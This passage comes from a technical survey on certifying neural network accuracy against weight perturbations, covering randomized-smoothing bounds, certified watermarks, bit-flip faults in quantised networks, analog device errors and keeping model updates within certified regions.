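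### The Gaussian bound

Add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation s to every nominal weight, and let p be the average of the test-set accuracy A(V) over the noisy weight vectors V. Now suppose that someone changes the nominal weights by a perturbation d of Euclidean size at most r, and that the noise is then added to the changed weights. The new average satisfies

noisy accuracy at W + d ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

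where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, so at r = 0.5s the bound is Φ(1.145), or about 0.87.

| Noisy accuracy p before the change | r = 0.5s | r = s | r = 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The formula comes from work on perturbed inputs, in particular *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the formula depends only on p, the noise level and the radius, not on the model's architecture.

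The proof works out the worst function that A could be, given only that its values lie between 0 and 1 and that its average around W is p. Let t measure how far a noisy weight vector lies from W in the direction of d. Noise around W + d produces that vector more often than noise around W does, by the factor

exp((tr − r²/2)/s²)

This factor depends on the vector only through t, and it grows with t. The average around W + d is therefore lowest when the function is accurate where the factor is smallest. The worst function equals 1 where t is below some cut-off c, and 0 beyond it. Moving accuracy from points with a larger factor to points with a smaller one turns any other function with the same p into this one. This keeps the average around W at p and can only lower the average around W + d. This argument is known in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful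 test between two hypotheses.

When the noise is centred at W, t has mean 0 and standard deviation s, so the cut-off must be c = sΦ⁻¹(p). When the noise is centred at W + d, t has mean r, and the bound is the probability that t is below c, which is Φ((c − r)/s).

No one can improve the bound using p alone, because the worst function attains it exactly. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes such certificates as lower bounds over all classifiers with the same response to the noise, so they may underestimate the robustness of the particular classifier being certified. Measuring the response to several noise distributions would narrow that set of classifiers.

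The bound also gives a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) expresses it as a limit of r/s on how much Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed function can change, even if the original function is not smooth. Evans and Tanner had to estimate their constant from gradients at the nominal weights, and *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a local one. Smoothing gives a proven constant, but it applies to the smoothed function rather than the original.

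### Noisy networks and the deployed network

The three-weight network from the first section shows how much that function can differ from the network itself. With s = 0.4, about 95.5% of noisy copies classify the example correctly. A perturbation of Euclidean size 0.75 can lower one output weight by 0.53 and raise the other by the same amount, which makes the network itself misclassify the example. The bound still guarantees that at least 43% of noisy copies are correct after any perturbation of that size, and the true share after this one is 45%. At a radius of 0.2, the network is correct at every weight vector in the ball, but the bound guarantees only that at least 88% of noisy copies are correct.

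The guarantee is therefore useful only to someone who runs the noisy copies of the network. Running a network on analog hardware may amount to this, because device errors perturb the weights. If those errors were independent and Gaussian with equal variance, p would be the average accuracy over manufactured chips, and the bound would cover an additional systematic shift in the weights, such as drift.

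One could also draw the noise once and deploy the resulting network. An average says little about one draw, but the same bound covers percentiles. Apply it to the yes-or-no question of whether a noisy network reaches accuracy a. If a share Φ(r/s) of the noisy networks do so before the change, at least half do so afterwards. Hence

median accuracy after a change of size r ≥ the Φ(−r/s) percentile before it

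At r = s this is about the 16th percentile, and at r = 0.5s it is about the 31st. Guaranteeing that 90% of draws, instead of half, reach accuracy a after a change of size s requires 98.9% of them to reach it beforehand.

### Using the whole test set at once

A is the accuracy on the whole test set, so the same weight change applies to every example, whereas per-example certificates allow a different change for each. The bound computed from p does not benefit from this restriction. Applying the formula to each example's own noisy accuracy and averaging the results always gives a bound at least as high, because the formula is convex in p.

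The gain comes from using percentiles instead of the average. If every nominal weight is 1.645s in the earlier example of 100 unit vectors, each of which depends on its own weight, then each example fails in 5% of noise draws. This makes p 0.95 and the averaged bound at r = s 74%. The bound is this low because it must also hold for a network on which all 100 examples fail together. Here the examples fail independently, so the 16th percentile of accuracy over the noise draws is 93%. The median accuracy over the noise draws after any weight change of size s is therefore at least 93%.

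*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) reports a similar effect for changes to images. Smoothing the overall share of matching watermark bits gave stronger certificates than the methods that treat the bits as labels, and the paper attributes this to correlations between the bits.

### How many samples the confidence takes

Since p is unknown, a certificate has to use a lower confidence limit from n noise draws. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) notes that the certificate therefore holds only with some probability, which more draws can bring as close to one as desired. It also constructs a simple classifier for which rounding errors produce false certificates, and proposes a version of the method that avoids them.

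Hoeffding's inequality gives the same deduction here as for unseen data, 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 draws at 99% confidence. This reduces a measured 95% to 93.5% and lowers the guarantee at r = s from 74% to 70%. With 100,000 draws, the guarantee is about 73%. The same estimate of p can be used for every radius.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all 10,000 sampled noisy networks reach accuracy a, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that at least 99.954% of all such networks would, so the certificate for the median extends to a radius of 3.3s. Ten times as many samples extend it only to 3.9s. This limit is why the certified accuracy curves in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* fall gradually and then drop to zero.

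### Certified watermarks

*CRFL* (2021) smoothed over weights in federated learning, where many parties train one model together, before anyone certified watermarks this way. It limits the size of the weights and adds noise to them during training, then smooths again at test time. The certificate gives conditions under which a model trained with some poisoned contributions predicts the same as a clean one.

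*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) certifies a network's accuracy on its watermark images, called the trigger set. To check a suspect model, the owner adds noise to many copies of its weights and takes the median trigger-set accuracy. The certificate is the percentile bound above and covers every weight change within a Euclidean ball. Bansal and colleagues let all the weights of ResNet-18 vary, whereas Goldberger and colleagues computed exact answers for the output layer of a network with 150 hidden units.

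An ordinarily trained watermark would not survive the noise, so the program also adds noise during training. After each pass through the ordinary images, it adds noise to the weights and trains on the trigger images. The noise rises to its full level, s = 1, in 20 steps because starting there makes training unstable. At each step, the program averages gradients over 100 draws of the noise. The noisy training begins after five epochs of normal training, to protect accuracy on ordinary images. Training takes about twice as long as usual, and CIFAR-10 test accuracy falls from 89.3% to 86.0%.

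They used three kinds of trigger image and 10,000 noise draws. The table gives the certified median trigger-set accuracy.

| Data and trigger | r = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added text | 100% | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, added noise | 100% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, unrelated images | 100% | 94% | 45% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, added text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
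| CIFAR-10, added noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 0% |

These rows can be read as percentiles across the noisy networks. With added text on CIFAR-10, r = 0.6 corresponds to the 27th percentile and r = 1.2 to about the 12th, so nearly three quarters of the noisy networks recognise every trigger image, while roughly one in nine recognises almost none. Because the failures are mostly concentrated in the same networks, the percentile bound gains much less here than for the 100 unit vectors.

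More noise gives larger certificates but somewhat lower accuracy. Raising s to 1.2 increased the certified figure at r = 1 from 51% to 98% and reduced test accuracy to 84.2%. At s = 1.5, training failed with the same settings. Bansal and colleagues do not report the confidence level behind their figures.

To find the largest radius worth certifying, they used gradient descent on the weights to lower the network's ordinary accuracy. It fell to 80.5% at a distance of 0.6 and to 8.4% at 1.8, no better than guessing. They conclude that certifying a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless. This is doubtful, because a ball that contains one ruined network also contains many good ones. A thief wants to keep the accuracy, and the removal attempts in the same paper moved the weights out of the certified ball within the first epoch of training.

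The watermark often survived far outside that ball, at least under the noisy test. On CIFAR-10, 50 epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate left the median noisy accuracy on the trigger set at 100%. When tested without noise, the same network recognised 9.4% of the trigger images, compared with 17.2% for a watermark trained without noise. Two other attacks, both forms of retraining, brought the noisy accuracy to zero in under 40 seconds, though the network still recognised at least 56% of the trigger images when tested without noise.

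These certificates do not cover the ordinary test images. The theorem applies to those images too, but certifying accuracy on them would require the network to classify them correctly under the same noise, and Bansal and colleagues added noise only while training on the trigger set.

Some newer watermarks instead use Gaussian noise as the watermark itself. *GaussMark* (2025) adds a fixed random perturbation to a language model's weights and detects it later with a statistical test. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) perturbs the biases of the last layer, and its proof that removing the watermark requires large changes depends on an assumption about what the attacker knows. Neither gives a guarantee that holds for every weight vector in a ball.

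### Fine-tuned language models

The closest successor, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), applies the Gaussian bound to a model's benchmark score, with d as the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. The bound then holds for any fine-tuning data, including data chosen to do harm.

Their main example tests Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests it should refuse. Using 100,000 samples, they report with 99% confidence that the noisy safety score is at least 0.9 at s = 0.003. (An appendix gives s = 0.03, but the model's coding score was already zero at noise of 0.006, so 0.003 is more plausible.) The bound then guarantees a score of at least 0.61 after a change of size 0.003. They list 0.01 as the radius of the guaranteed region, but the formula guarantees only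 0.02 at that distance, and every fine-tuned model they measured had moved further.

They suggest sampling the noise once and using the resulting model, and they use a Lipschitz constant of the benchmark score to bound how far that model's score can fall below the average. A score that counts right and wrong answers has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps as the weights change. The percentile bound applies to a single draw and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

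Chen and colleagues also propose that random noise gives an empirical upper limit on the harm from well-meant fine-tuning. Their data on a small GPT-2 model do not support this when noise and fine-tuning are compared at equal distances from the original weights. Fine-tuning on web text raised the loss on the original data from 3.05 to 3.51, while noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far raised it only to 3.07. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers even harmless training towards the directions in which safety is fragile.

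Training with noise helps. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with weight noise of 0.01, it tolerated noise better and forgot less during later fine-tuning. If the noisy score stays the same, doubling the noise level s doubles the certified radius.

### The dimension problem

The certified radius is small compared with the length of the Gaussian noise when a network has many weights. With d weights, the noise has Euclidean length close to s√d, so a network with a million weights must stay accurate under random changes of length about 1,000s. But the bound covers only changes up to a few multiples of s; at p = 0.95, for example, it falls to 50% at r = 1.645s.

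| Network | Weights | s | Length of noise | Radius for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 watermark | about 11 million | 1 | about 3,300 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 7 billion | 0.003 | about 250 | 0.003 |

Random noise can do much less harm than a worst-case change of the same length, because noise of length 1,000s moves the weights only about s in any one direction, and the harmful direction may be a single one. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in several language models, and all measured capabilities collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Much of the gap between random and worst-case changes is therefore real for the deployed models.

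The result is worse still for a box, where each of the d weights can move by up to e. The corners of the box lie at distance e√d from its center, so a radius of r = s covers them only if e ≤ s/√d. With a million weights, each weight can move by at most a thousandth of the noise level that the network has to tolerate.

One reply is to shape the noise. If weight j receives noise of standard deviation s_j, dividing each weight by its own s_j brings back the original proof, and r/s becomes

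√(the sum of (d_j/s_j)² over all weights)

The certified region is now an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. This helps if a network tolerates large changes to some weights but only small changes to others. *AsFT* (2025) finds that language models differ in this way: they stay safe when their weights move far along the direction that alignment training took, but quickly become less safe along a harmful direction. For perturbed inputs, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) keeps its certificates sound by choosing the noise distribution based on the clean input and using the same distribution for every perturbed version. For perturbed weights, the network's owner would likewise have to choose the distribution based on the nominal weights, before seeing the altered ones.

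Another option is to restrict the noise to a subspace. Noise in 100 directions has length 10s, however many weights the network has, but the certificate covers only changes within those 100 directions. That may be enough for a team that freezes the rest of the model during updates, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can change any weight.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds noise to the weights one subspace at a time. The method guarantees that the resulting model resembles one retrained without the deleted data, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for all weights within a given distance of the original ones. No published work appears to have used shaped or confined noise to certify test accuracy against weight perturbations.

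## Quantised weights and bit flips

A noise-based certificate covers a Euclidean ball around the weights, which suits small changes spread over many weights. But memory errors often change very few weights, sometimes by a large amount. When the network stores its weights as small integers, these errors can also produce only finitely many possible sets of weights.

An 8-bit quantised weight is an integer between −128 and 127, which the network multiplies by a step size shared by the whole layer. In the usual format, two's complement, seven of the bits have the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the eighth, the sign bit, has the value −128. For example, 85 is stored as 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. A fault that flips its sign bit turns it into −43, and a fault that flips one of the other seven bits turns it into 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117 or 21. In this section, the stored integers are the nominal weights.

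### Counting the cases

Because the set is finite, one can verify exactly by running the network with each possible set of flips and looking for an error, instead of working with polynomials in real unknowns. The table assumes a million 8-bit weights and a computer that can run the network a million times per second.

| Fault | Cases | Time per test image |
|---|---|---|
| One flip | 8 million | 8 seconds |
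| Up to four flips in one weight | 162 million | under 3 minutes |
| Two flips anywhere | 3.2 × 10¹³ | about a year |
| Three flips anywhere | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 million years |

For single flips, the search also gives the exact worst-case accuracy. It tests each altered network on the whole test set, so the same flip applies to every example, and takes the lowest accuracy. This takes about 22 hours with 10,000 images.

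The worst case over many flips is still manageable to compute if they all fall in the last layer. For a given example and wrong class, each flip changes the difference between the correct and wrong classes' scores by a fixed amount, and these amounts add up, even for two bits of the same weight. The worst set of k flips is therefore the k flips that are most harmful individually. In earlier layers, the effects of several flips can multiply or pass through ReLUs, so this shortcut fails.

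### Why norm balls describe flips poorly

Suppose the three-weight network from the first section uses 4-bit integers and a step size of 0.5. It stores w = 1 as the integer 2, p = 2 as 4 and q = 1 as 2. Five of the 12 possible single-bit flips cause an error or a tie. They change p to 0 or −2, q to 3, or w to 0 or −3.

A box certificate cannot separate the two groups. Every certified box has a radius below 0.5, the exact radius of this network, but even the smallest flip moves a weight by 0.5. The certified boxes therefore contain no flips, even though flipping the lowest bit of any one weight is safe.

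Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, half of its range. A box large enough to include that flip also lets every other weight change by 128 steps, and few networks would stay accurate under such changes. A Euclidean ball of the same radius is less extreme but still includes one-step changes to 16,384 weights at once. The number of flipped bits or affected weights is a better measure of the size of these faults.

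Floating-point weights are more vulnerable to bit flips than quantised ones because flipping one exponent bit can change 0.078125 to 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They consider floating-point networks so easy to break that testing them with attacks makes more sense than verifying them.

### Verifying one altered weight

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter any one weight or bias, flipping up to four of its bits. They chose this limit because of Rowhammer, an attack that reads rows of memory repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer tools can typically cause only a single flip in a network.

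Their program, BFAVerifier, applies the backward linear bounds described earlier to one uncertain parameter at a time, with separate intervals for its negative and positive values. The input may vary as well, so the program must bound the product of an uncertain weight and the ReLU of an uncertain sum z, which it does in one step. For example, suppose the weight lies between 1 and 3, z lies between −1 and 3, and the lower line for the ReLU is z itself. At z = −1, bounding the ReLU first and multiplying afterwards gives a lower bound of −3, while the joint bound gives −1, which is closer to the true product of 0.

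Any parameters still in doubt undergo an exact mixed-integer check. The check assigns a binary variable to each possible altered value of these parameters and requires exactly one of the variables to be 1, so each solution represents a single fault.

BFAVerifier's linear bounds save most of the computing time when the input varies. In tests on sampled parameters of 28 digit classifiers, checking every altered 8-bit network separately took about 488 GPU hours, while the bounds took about 15. The bounds proved 99.0% of the sampled 8-bit parameters safe against one bit flip with a fixed image, and 95.1% safe against four flips with the largest range of inputs.

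The full procedure has to cover every parameter. For each question, it has up to one hour to determine whether any allowed fault can break a property that the unaltered network satisfies. The next table gives the results.

| Networks | Questions | Proved safe | Fault found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small digit classifiers (8-bit, one flip, fixed image) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit classifiers, three layers of 100 units | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
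| Digit classifiers, five layers of 100 units | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The first row is part of a set of 2,160 questions about small networks, all of which the program decided. A question counts as decided if the program either verifies that no attack exists or finds a working one, although Zhang and colleagues describe this result as verifying that attacks are absent. On the aircraft networks, the program found a working attack in 133 of the 147 questions it decided.

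Size alone does not explain which of the small networks are vulnerable. With five hidden layers, the network with 30 units per layer was safe on all 20 images, and the one with 50 units per layer failed on all 20. The larger network's certified accuracy on those images is therefore zero, though its worst-case accuracy could be higher.

Computing the bounds took 30 seconds to 6 minutes on average for the small networks in the first row, and 12 to 35 minutes for those with 100 units per layer. The exact check took under a second for the small networks and averaged 7 to 13 minutes for 4-bit networks with 100 units per layer and the largest range of inputs. The largest networks with full results have about 130,000 parameters. Other networks, with up to 6 million parameters, appear only in the tests on sampled parameters.

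Direct enumeration would be a useful comparison for a fixed input. The smallest classifier has about 8,300 parameters, so testing all single-bit flips requires only about 66,000 runs, which should take far less than the 30 seconds spent computing the bounds. BFAVerifier is more valuable when the input can vary, because enumeration cannot cover infinitely many inputs.

A partial result can also show which parameters to protect. The bounds usually prove more than 99% of the parameters safe for a given property. If the hardware protects the rest from flips, no fault in a single parameter can break that property. A guarantee for a whole test set would require protecting every parameter that the bounds leave in doubt for at least one example.

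Two altered weights are much harder to handle than one. The linear bounds allow several uncertain parameters at once, but even a network with 130,000 parameters has about 8 billion pairs of them. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs so that one calculation covers many of them.

### Complexity in finite precision

When weights are stored as integers, the fault question is in NP, because a list of flipped bits serves as a short proof. Wurm's hardness result for real-valued weights does not carry over to this case.

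For one example and a fixed limit k on the number of flips, the question is in P. A network with K weights of b bits has at most about (Kb)ᵏ sets of k flips, which is polynomial in K and b, although checking them all is impractical for k = 3.

The question is NP-complete if the number of flips has no fixed limit, as the 3-SAT network of Sälzer and Lange shows. Suppose the first-layer biases hold the values of the formula's variables, all start at 0, and faults can flip only their lowest bits. Each set of flips then corresponds to a truth assignment, and as before, the margin can reach zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

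Some papers report a higher complexity for quantised networks, but for a different problem. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* proved in 2020 that verifying these networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits (the technical report gives the full argument). PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger.

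Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove the matching upper bound, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete. They keep the weights fixed and ask whether some input satisfies one condition while the network's output on it satisfies another. The weights are given as exact rationals, and the number of bits used for the arithmetic is specified separately.

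| Network | Linear conditions | Conditions on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, upper bound not matched |

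The jump in the second column depends on how the number of bits is specified. A width of one million takes seven digits to write, but an input of that width takes a million bits, so an input no longer serves as a short proof. The algorithm behind the upper bound avoids storing numbers in full by reading them one bit at a time, starting with the lowest, and storing little more than the carries. In general floating point, numbers with very different exponents must be aligned before they are added, which can require storing too many bits.

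Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity to the richer conditions rather than to quantisation. But the conditions do not seem to be enough on their own, since their table lists the problem for already quantised networks as still NP-complete under the same conditions. An 8-bit network in a device is one of these easier cases, and the PSPACE result does not apply to bit flips in its weights.

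### Where flips do the most damage

Random bit errors have a simpler theory. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, let each bit of a B-bit integer weight flip independently with probability p. For a weighted sum with inputs x, the variance of the error, in squared steps, is

p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × ‖x‖²

and the expected squared error adds a systematic term proportional to p². For 8 bits the middle factor is 21,845. The sign bit contributes 16,384 of this, or 75%, and each lower bit contributes a quarter as much as the one above it.

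Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision, sparse connections, bounded activations and fewer layers make networks more tolerant. For integer weights, the claim about precision depends on the units. If the step size is M/127 for 8 bits and M/7 for 4 bits, where M is the largest absolute weight, the variance per unit of ‖x‖² is about 1.35p(1 − p)M² for 8 bits and 1.73p(1 − p)M² for 4 bits, so the formula gives 4-bit weights no advantage at the same error rate per bit. Integers do have a clear advantage over floating-point numbers, because they have no exponent to corrupt.

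Damage also differs between layers. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, estimated how much damage an attack on each weight of an 8-bit ResNet-18 would do. The 1% of weights with the highest estimates lay in layers that hold 24.8% of the network. In all the networks they studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile and the large late layers were robust. This pattern is not universal. Zhang and colleagues found the largest share of vulnerable parameters in the early layers of the aircraft networks but in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers.

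### Designs that tolerate errors

Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, change the training loss to widen the margin between the correct class's score and the others. This raised accuracy by up to 15% at a bit error rate of 1%, without simulating any flips during training. A larger margin helps only if it grows proportionally more than the damage from each flip. Scaling up the output weights increases both in the same proportion, so it does not help.

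Another approach replaces the weights with lookup tables. In the networks that Bacellar and colleagues favour, each unit reads a few binary inputs, uses them as an address in a small table, and outputs the bit stored there. With six inputs, a flipped table entry matters for only one of 64 input patterns. The last layer counts votes for each class, so k flips in its tables can reduce the correct class's lead by at most k votes. This worst-case guarantee covers only the last layer, because a flip in an earlier layer can change the addresses that several later units read. In experiments with random flips, these networks stayed accurate at error rates where floating-point networks lost accuracy sharply. Nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large convolutional networks or transformers.

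Both papers measure or calculate averages over random flips. As with analog noise, such averages can hide a disastrous fault. If flipping exactly one of a network's 8 million bits would ruin it, the average accuracy after a random flip hardly changes. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits out of roughly 90 million in ResNet-18, which reduced its accuracy on ten classes of small photographs to 10.1%, about the level of guessing.

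Their own design, SANAI, repairs the weights with an error-correcting code. It protects the high-order bits of the fragile layers and stores the check bits in the lowest bits of the robust layers, so it needs no extra memory. A secret key determines which weights share a codeword, the unit in which the code corrects errors, which spreads an attack on neighbouring weights across many codewords. After the 500-flip attack, the repair brought accuracy back to 94.9%. With random errors at rates up to 12%, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal in image classifiers and in language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

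The 12% figure depends on where the errors fall. The stronger of SANAI's two codes corrects up to 12 errors in a 127-bit codeword, but a 12% error rate across all 127 bits would cause about 15. The tests put errors only in the protected layers, not in the layers that hold the check bits, so only 48 data bits per codeword were exposed, with about six errors on average.

The same code also gives a worst-case guarantee against sign-bit flips. In the configuration for language models, each codeword covers 12 weights and therefore 12 sign bits. If the check bits are intact, the code can correct the errors even when an attack flips every sign bit in the protected layers. Attacks on several bits of each weight can cause more errors than the code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues report that an attacker who knows the code needs 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as in an undefended network.

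## How certified radii compare with real weight changes

A certificate is useful only if its weight ball contains the changes the network will undergo. Zubair and colleagues measure perturbations as a share of a layer's weight range, which makes ModelStar's results easy to compare with rounding and device errors. The sizes below assume a layer's weights run from −M to M.

| Real change | Largest move of any weight (share of range) |
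|---|---|
| Storage in 16-bit floating point (float16) | 0.024% |
| Rounding to 11-bit integers | 0.024% |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 0.20% |
| Analog devices with a check after writing | about 1.5% |
| Rounding to 4-bit integers | 3.3% |

All of these are small next to a flipped sign bit, which moves one 8-bit weight by half the range.

### Rounding and pruning

Integers with b bits divide the range into 2^b − 1 steps. Rounding to the nearest integer moves a weight by at most half a step:

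largest rounding error = range / (2 × (2^b − 1))

Rounding to 8 bits moves a weight by at most 1/510 of the range, or about 0.2%. ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images with the whole first layer uncertain, but only for changes of up to 0.03% of the range. Rounding to b bits stays within that limit if 2^b − 1 is at least 1,667, which needs at least 11 bits. Random rounding sometimes picks the farther of the two neighbouring integers, so it can move a weight by almost a full step and needs at least 12 bits.

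Certification can work better for later layers. With only the fifth layer uncertain, ModelStar verified 92 of 100 images at a perturbation of 0.2%, which is large enough to cover 8-bit rounding of that layer. But 8-bit storage usually rounds every layer, and ModelStar's experiments never had more than two uncertain layers.

The range also matters, because one unusually large weight makes every rounding step in its layer coarser. Training can help. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), a version of Tsai and colleagues' paper, finds that the weights of a network trained with their new loss are more concentrated than those of an ordinary network. If the range halves, rounding with one bit fewer gives the same absolute error.

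Rounding is a weak reason to want a certificate, however. A fixed rounding rule produces only one rounded network, and running it on the test set gives its exact accuracy with every layer rounded. The same goes for any pruned or fine-tuned network whose weights are known. A certificate is more useful when the weights differ from device to device, or when someone else will choose them later.

Pruning also shows that the number of altered weights is a poor guide to the distance. In Evans and Tanner's test on ResNet-18, setting 10% of the weights to zero moved the network by only 0.0020 in the Euclidean norm, inside their estimated threshold of 0.0032 for one image. Those roughly 1.1 million weights must have been almost zero already, with a typical size of around two millionths.

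### Analog devices

An analog accelerator often spreads one weight over several memory devices. *NeFT* (2023), for example, stores an 8-bit weight in four two-bit devices, where one step is worth 1, 4, 16 and 64 units respectively. If each device is off by at most t steps, the weight is off by at most 85t units. The largest weight value is 255, so the error is at most t/3 of that value, and this fraction is the same for any number of two-bit devices.

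*Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the device tolerance as 0.1 in one phrase and 0.06 in the next, which would mean 3.3% or 2% of the largest weight. Its experiments use 0.03, apparently as a share of the largest weight, and it cites earlier work in which checking and rewriting kept errors below 3%. For weights of both signs, 3% of the largest weight is 1.5% of the range, or 50 times the 0.03% at which ModelStar verified most images. The 3% perturbation also applies to all layers at once.

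Without the check, the error may have no upper limit. *NeFT* models each device's error as Gaussian, with a standard deviation stated relative to the device's largest conductance. The errors of the four devices combine into a weight error whose standard deviation, relative to the largest weight, is about 0.78 times as large. To contain the errors of a million weights with 99% probability, a box must extend 5.7 standard deviations in each direction. A device standard deviation of 1% would thus require a radius of about 4.5% of the largest weight.

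A single radius for all weights also does not match how weights change on some devices. *CorrectNet* (2022) uses a log-normal model, which multiplies each weight by a random factor, so changes scale with the size of the weight and zero weights do not change. ModelStar can represent a bounded version of this error because it accepts a separate interval for each weight.

Qin and colleagues' method, SWIM, avoids checking every device by checking only the weights whose errors would raise the loss most. They find that choosing weights by size or layer works poorly. SWIM reduces the average damage with fewer checks, but it leaves the unchecked weights without a proven error limit, so a box certificate would need some other physical limit for them.

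If the noise changes each time the weights are read, each test image is classified with different perturbed weights. A joint bound on worst-case accuracy assumes that all images share one perturbation, so it can be too optimistic in this case. The number of images certified individually is a safe lower bound on how many are classified correctly, provided the noise stays within the certified radius.

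### Searching for the worst case

At the analog tolerance, a search for harmful weight changes already nearly determines the worst-case accuracy of some networks. The number of correct predictions changes only in jumps, so its gradient can't guide the search. Yan, Hu and Shi instead sum a continuous function of the class scores over the test set and follow its gradient, keeping every weight within its limit. The resulting network's accuracy on the test set is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

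They found accuracies near zero for a small digit classifier, two classifiers of small photographs, and a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Even a perfect verifier could therefore certify almost nothing for these networks at that tolerance. Only more precise devices or different networks would help. Yet the same kind of write check reportedly keeps the average accuracy loss below 0.5%.

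The upper bound depends on the search used to find it. An earlier gradient attack with the same weight limits reduced accuracy only to about random guessing, which is 10% for ten classes. Tsai and colleagues tested their training method with an attack of this type, so the accuracies they report may be well above the true worst case.

No published study appears to report both a certified accuracy and the result of a dedicated worst-case search for the same network, test set and weight ball. Weng and colleagues come close, but they compare certified radii with attack sizes rather than two accuracies at the same radius. Evans and Tanner compare lower bounds with successful weight changes for single inputs.

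A fair comparison between a certificate and a search would need to vary the same layers in both. In a ten-layer linear network, Evans and Tanner changed the first k layers together and found that the total change needed to alter the prediction shrank as k grew. This is expected because a search over more layers can always leave the extra ones unchanged. So if a certificate covers one layer and the search changes all of them, part of the gap between their results comes from the extra layers and doesn't measure how loose the certificate is.

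### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Fine-tuning can easily move a model beyond its certified radius, as it did for every fine-tuned model that Chen and colleagues measured. Rounding can move it much further. If the typical weight in a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B is about 0.02, rounding the weights from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, moves the model a distance of roughly 3. That is about a thousand times the radius of 0.003 used in the certificate for Qwen2.5-7B, although such rounding usually does little harm.

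Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first compute a box of weights in which the old task's accuracy requirement holds, then keep the update inside it, so they don't have to certify whatever distance an update covers. The model's owner can do this without knowing the data or training method of the future update. They cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows makers of medical devices to plan model updates if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

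The computation adjusts each weight's lower and upper limits by gradient steps. Its objective rewards a larger box and penalises a box whose interval bound on accuracy falls below the requirement. The strength of the penalty changes during the optimisation. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the optimisation uses the probability of the correct class instead. The program then counts correct predictions under the interval bounds to obtain the certificate. One interval pass takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary run.

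Later training can use any method, as long as a final step moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint. With several tasks in sequence, the program takes the intersection of their boxes, where all the accuracy requirements hold. This intersection can only shrink as tasks are added. If the owner has kept examples of the earlier tasks, the program can instead compute a new box around the current weights.

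A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues noticed that the optimiser gave wide intervals to weights with little effect on the output and left almost no room to change the weights that the next task needed. Boxes from early in the optimisation allowed better learning than the larger, later ones. Their method therefore saves several boxes and chooses among them for each update, for example by taking the one closest to the proposed weights.

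They also tried freezing part of the network before computing the box. In one test, a classifier trained on one pair of digits had to learn a second pair without being told which pair an image came from.

| How the frozen weights were chosen | Share frozen | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None frozen in advance | 0% | 20% |
| Importance for the first pair | 5% | 39% |
| Importance for the second pair, from a sample of its data | 82.5% | 73% |

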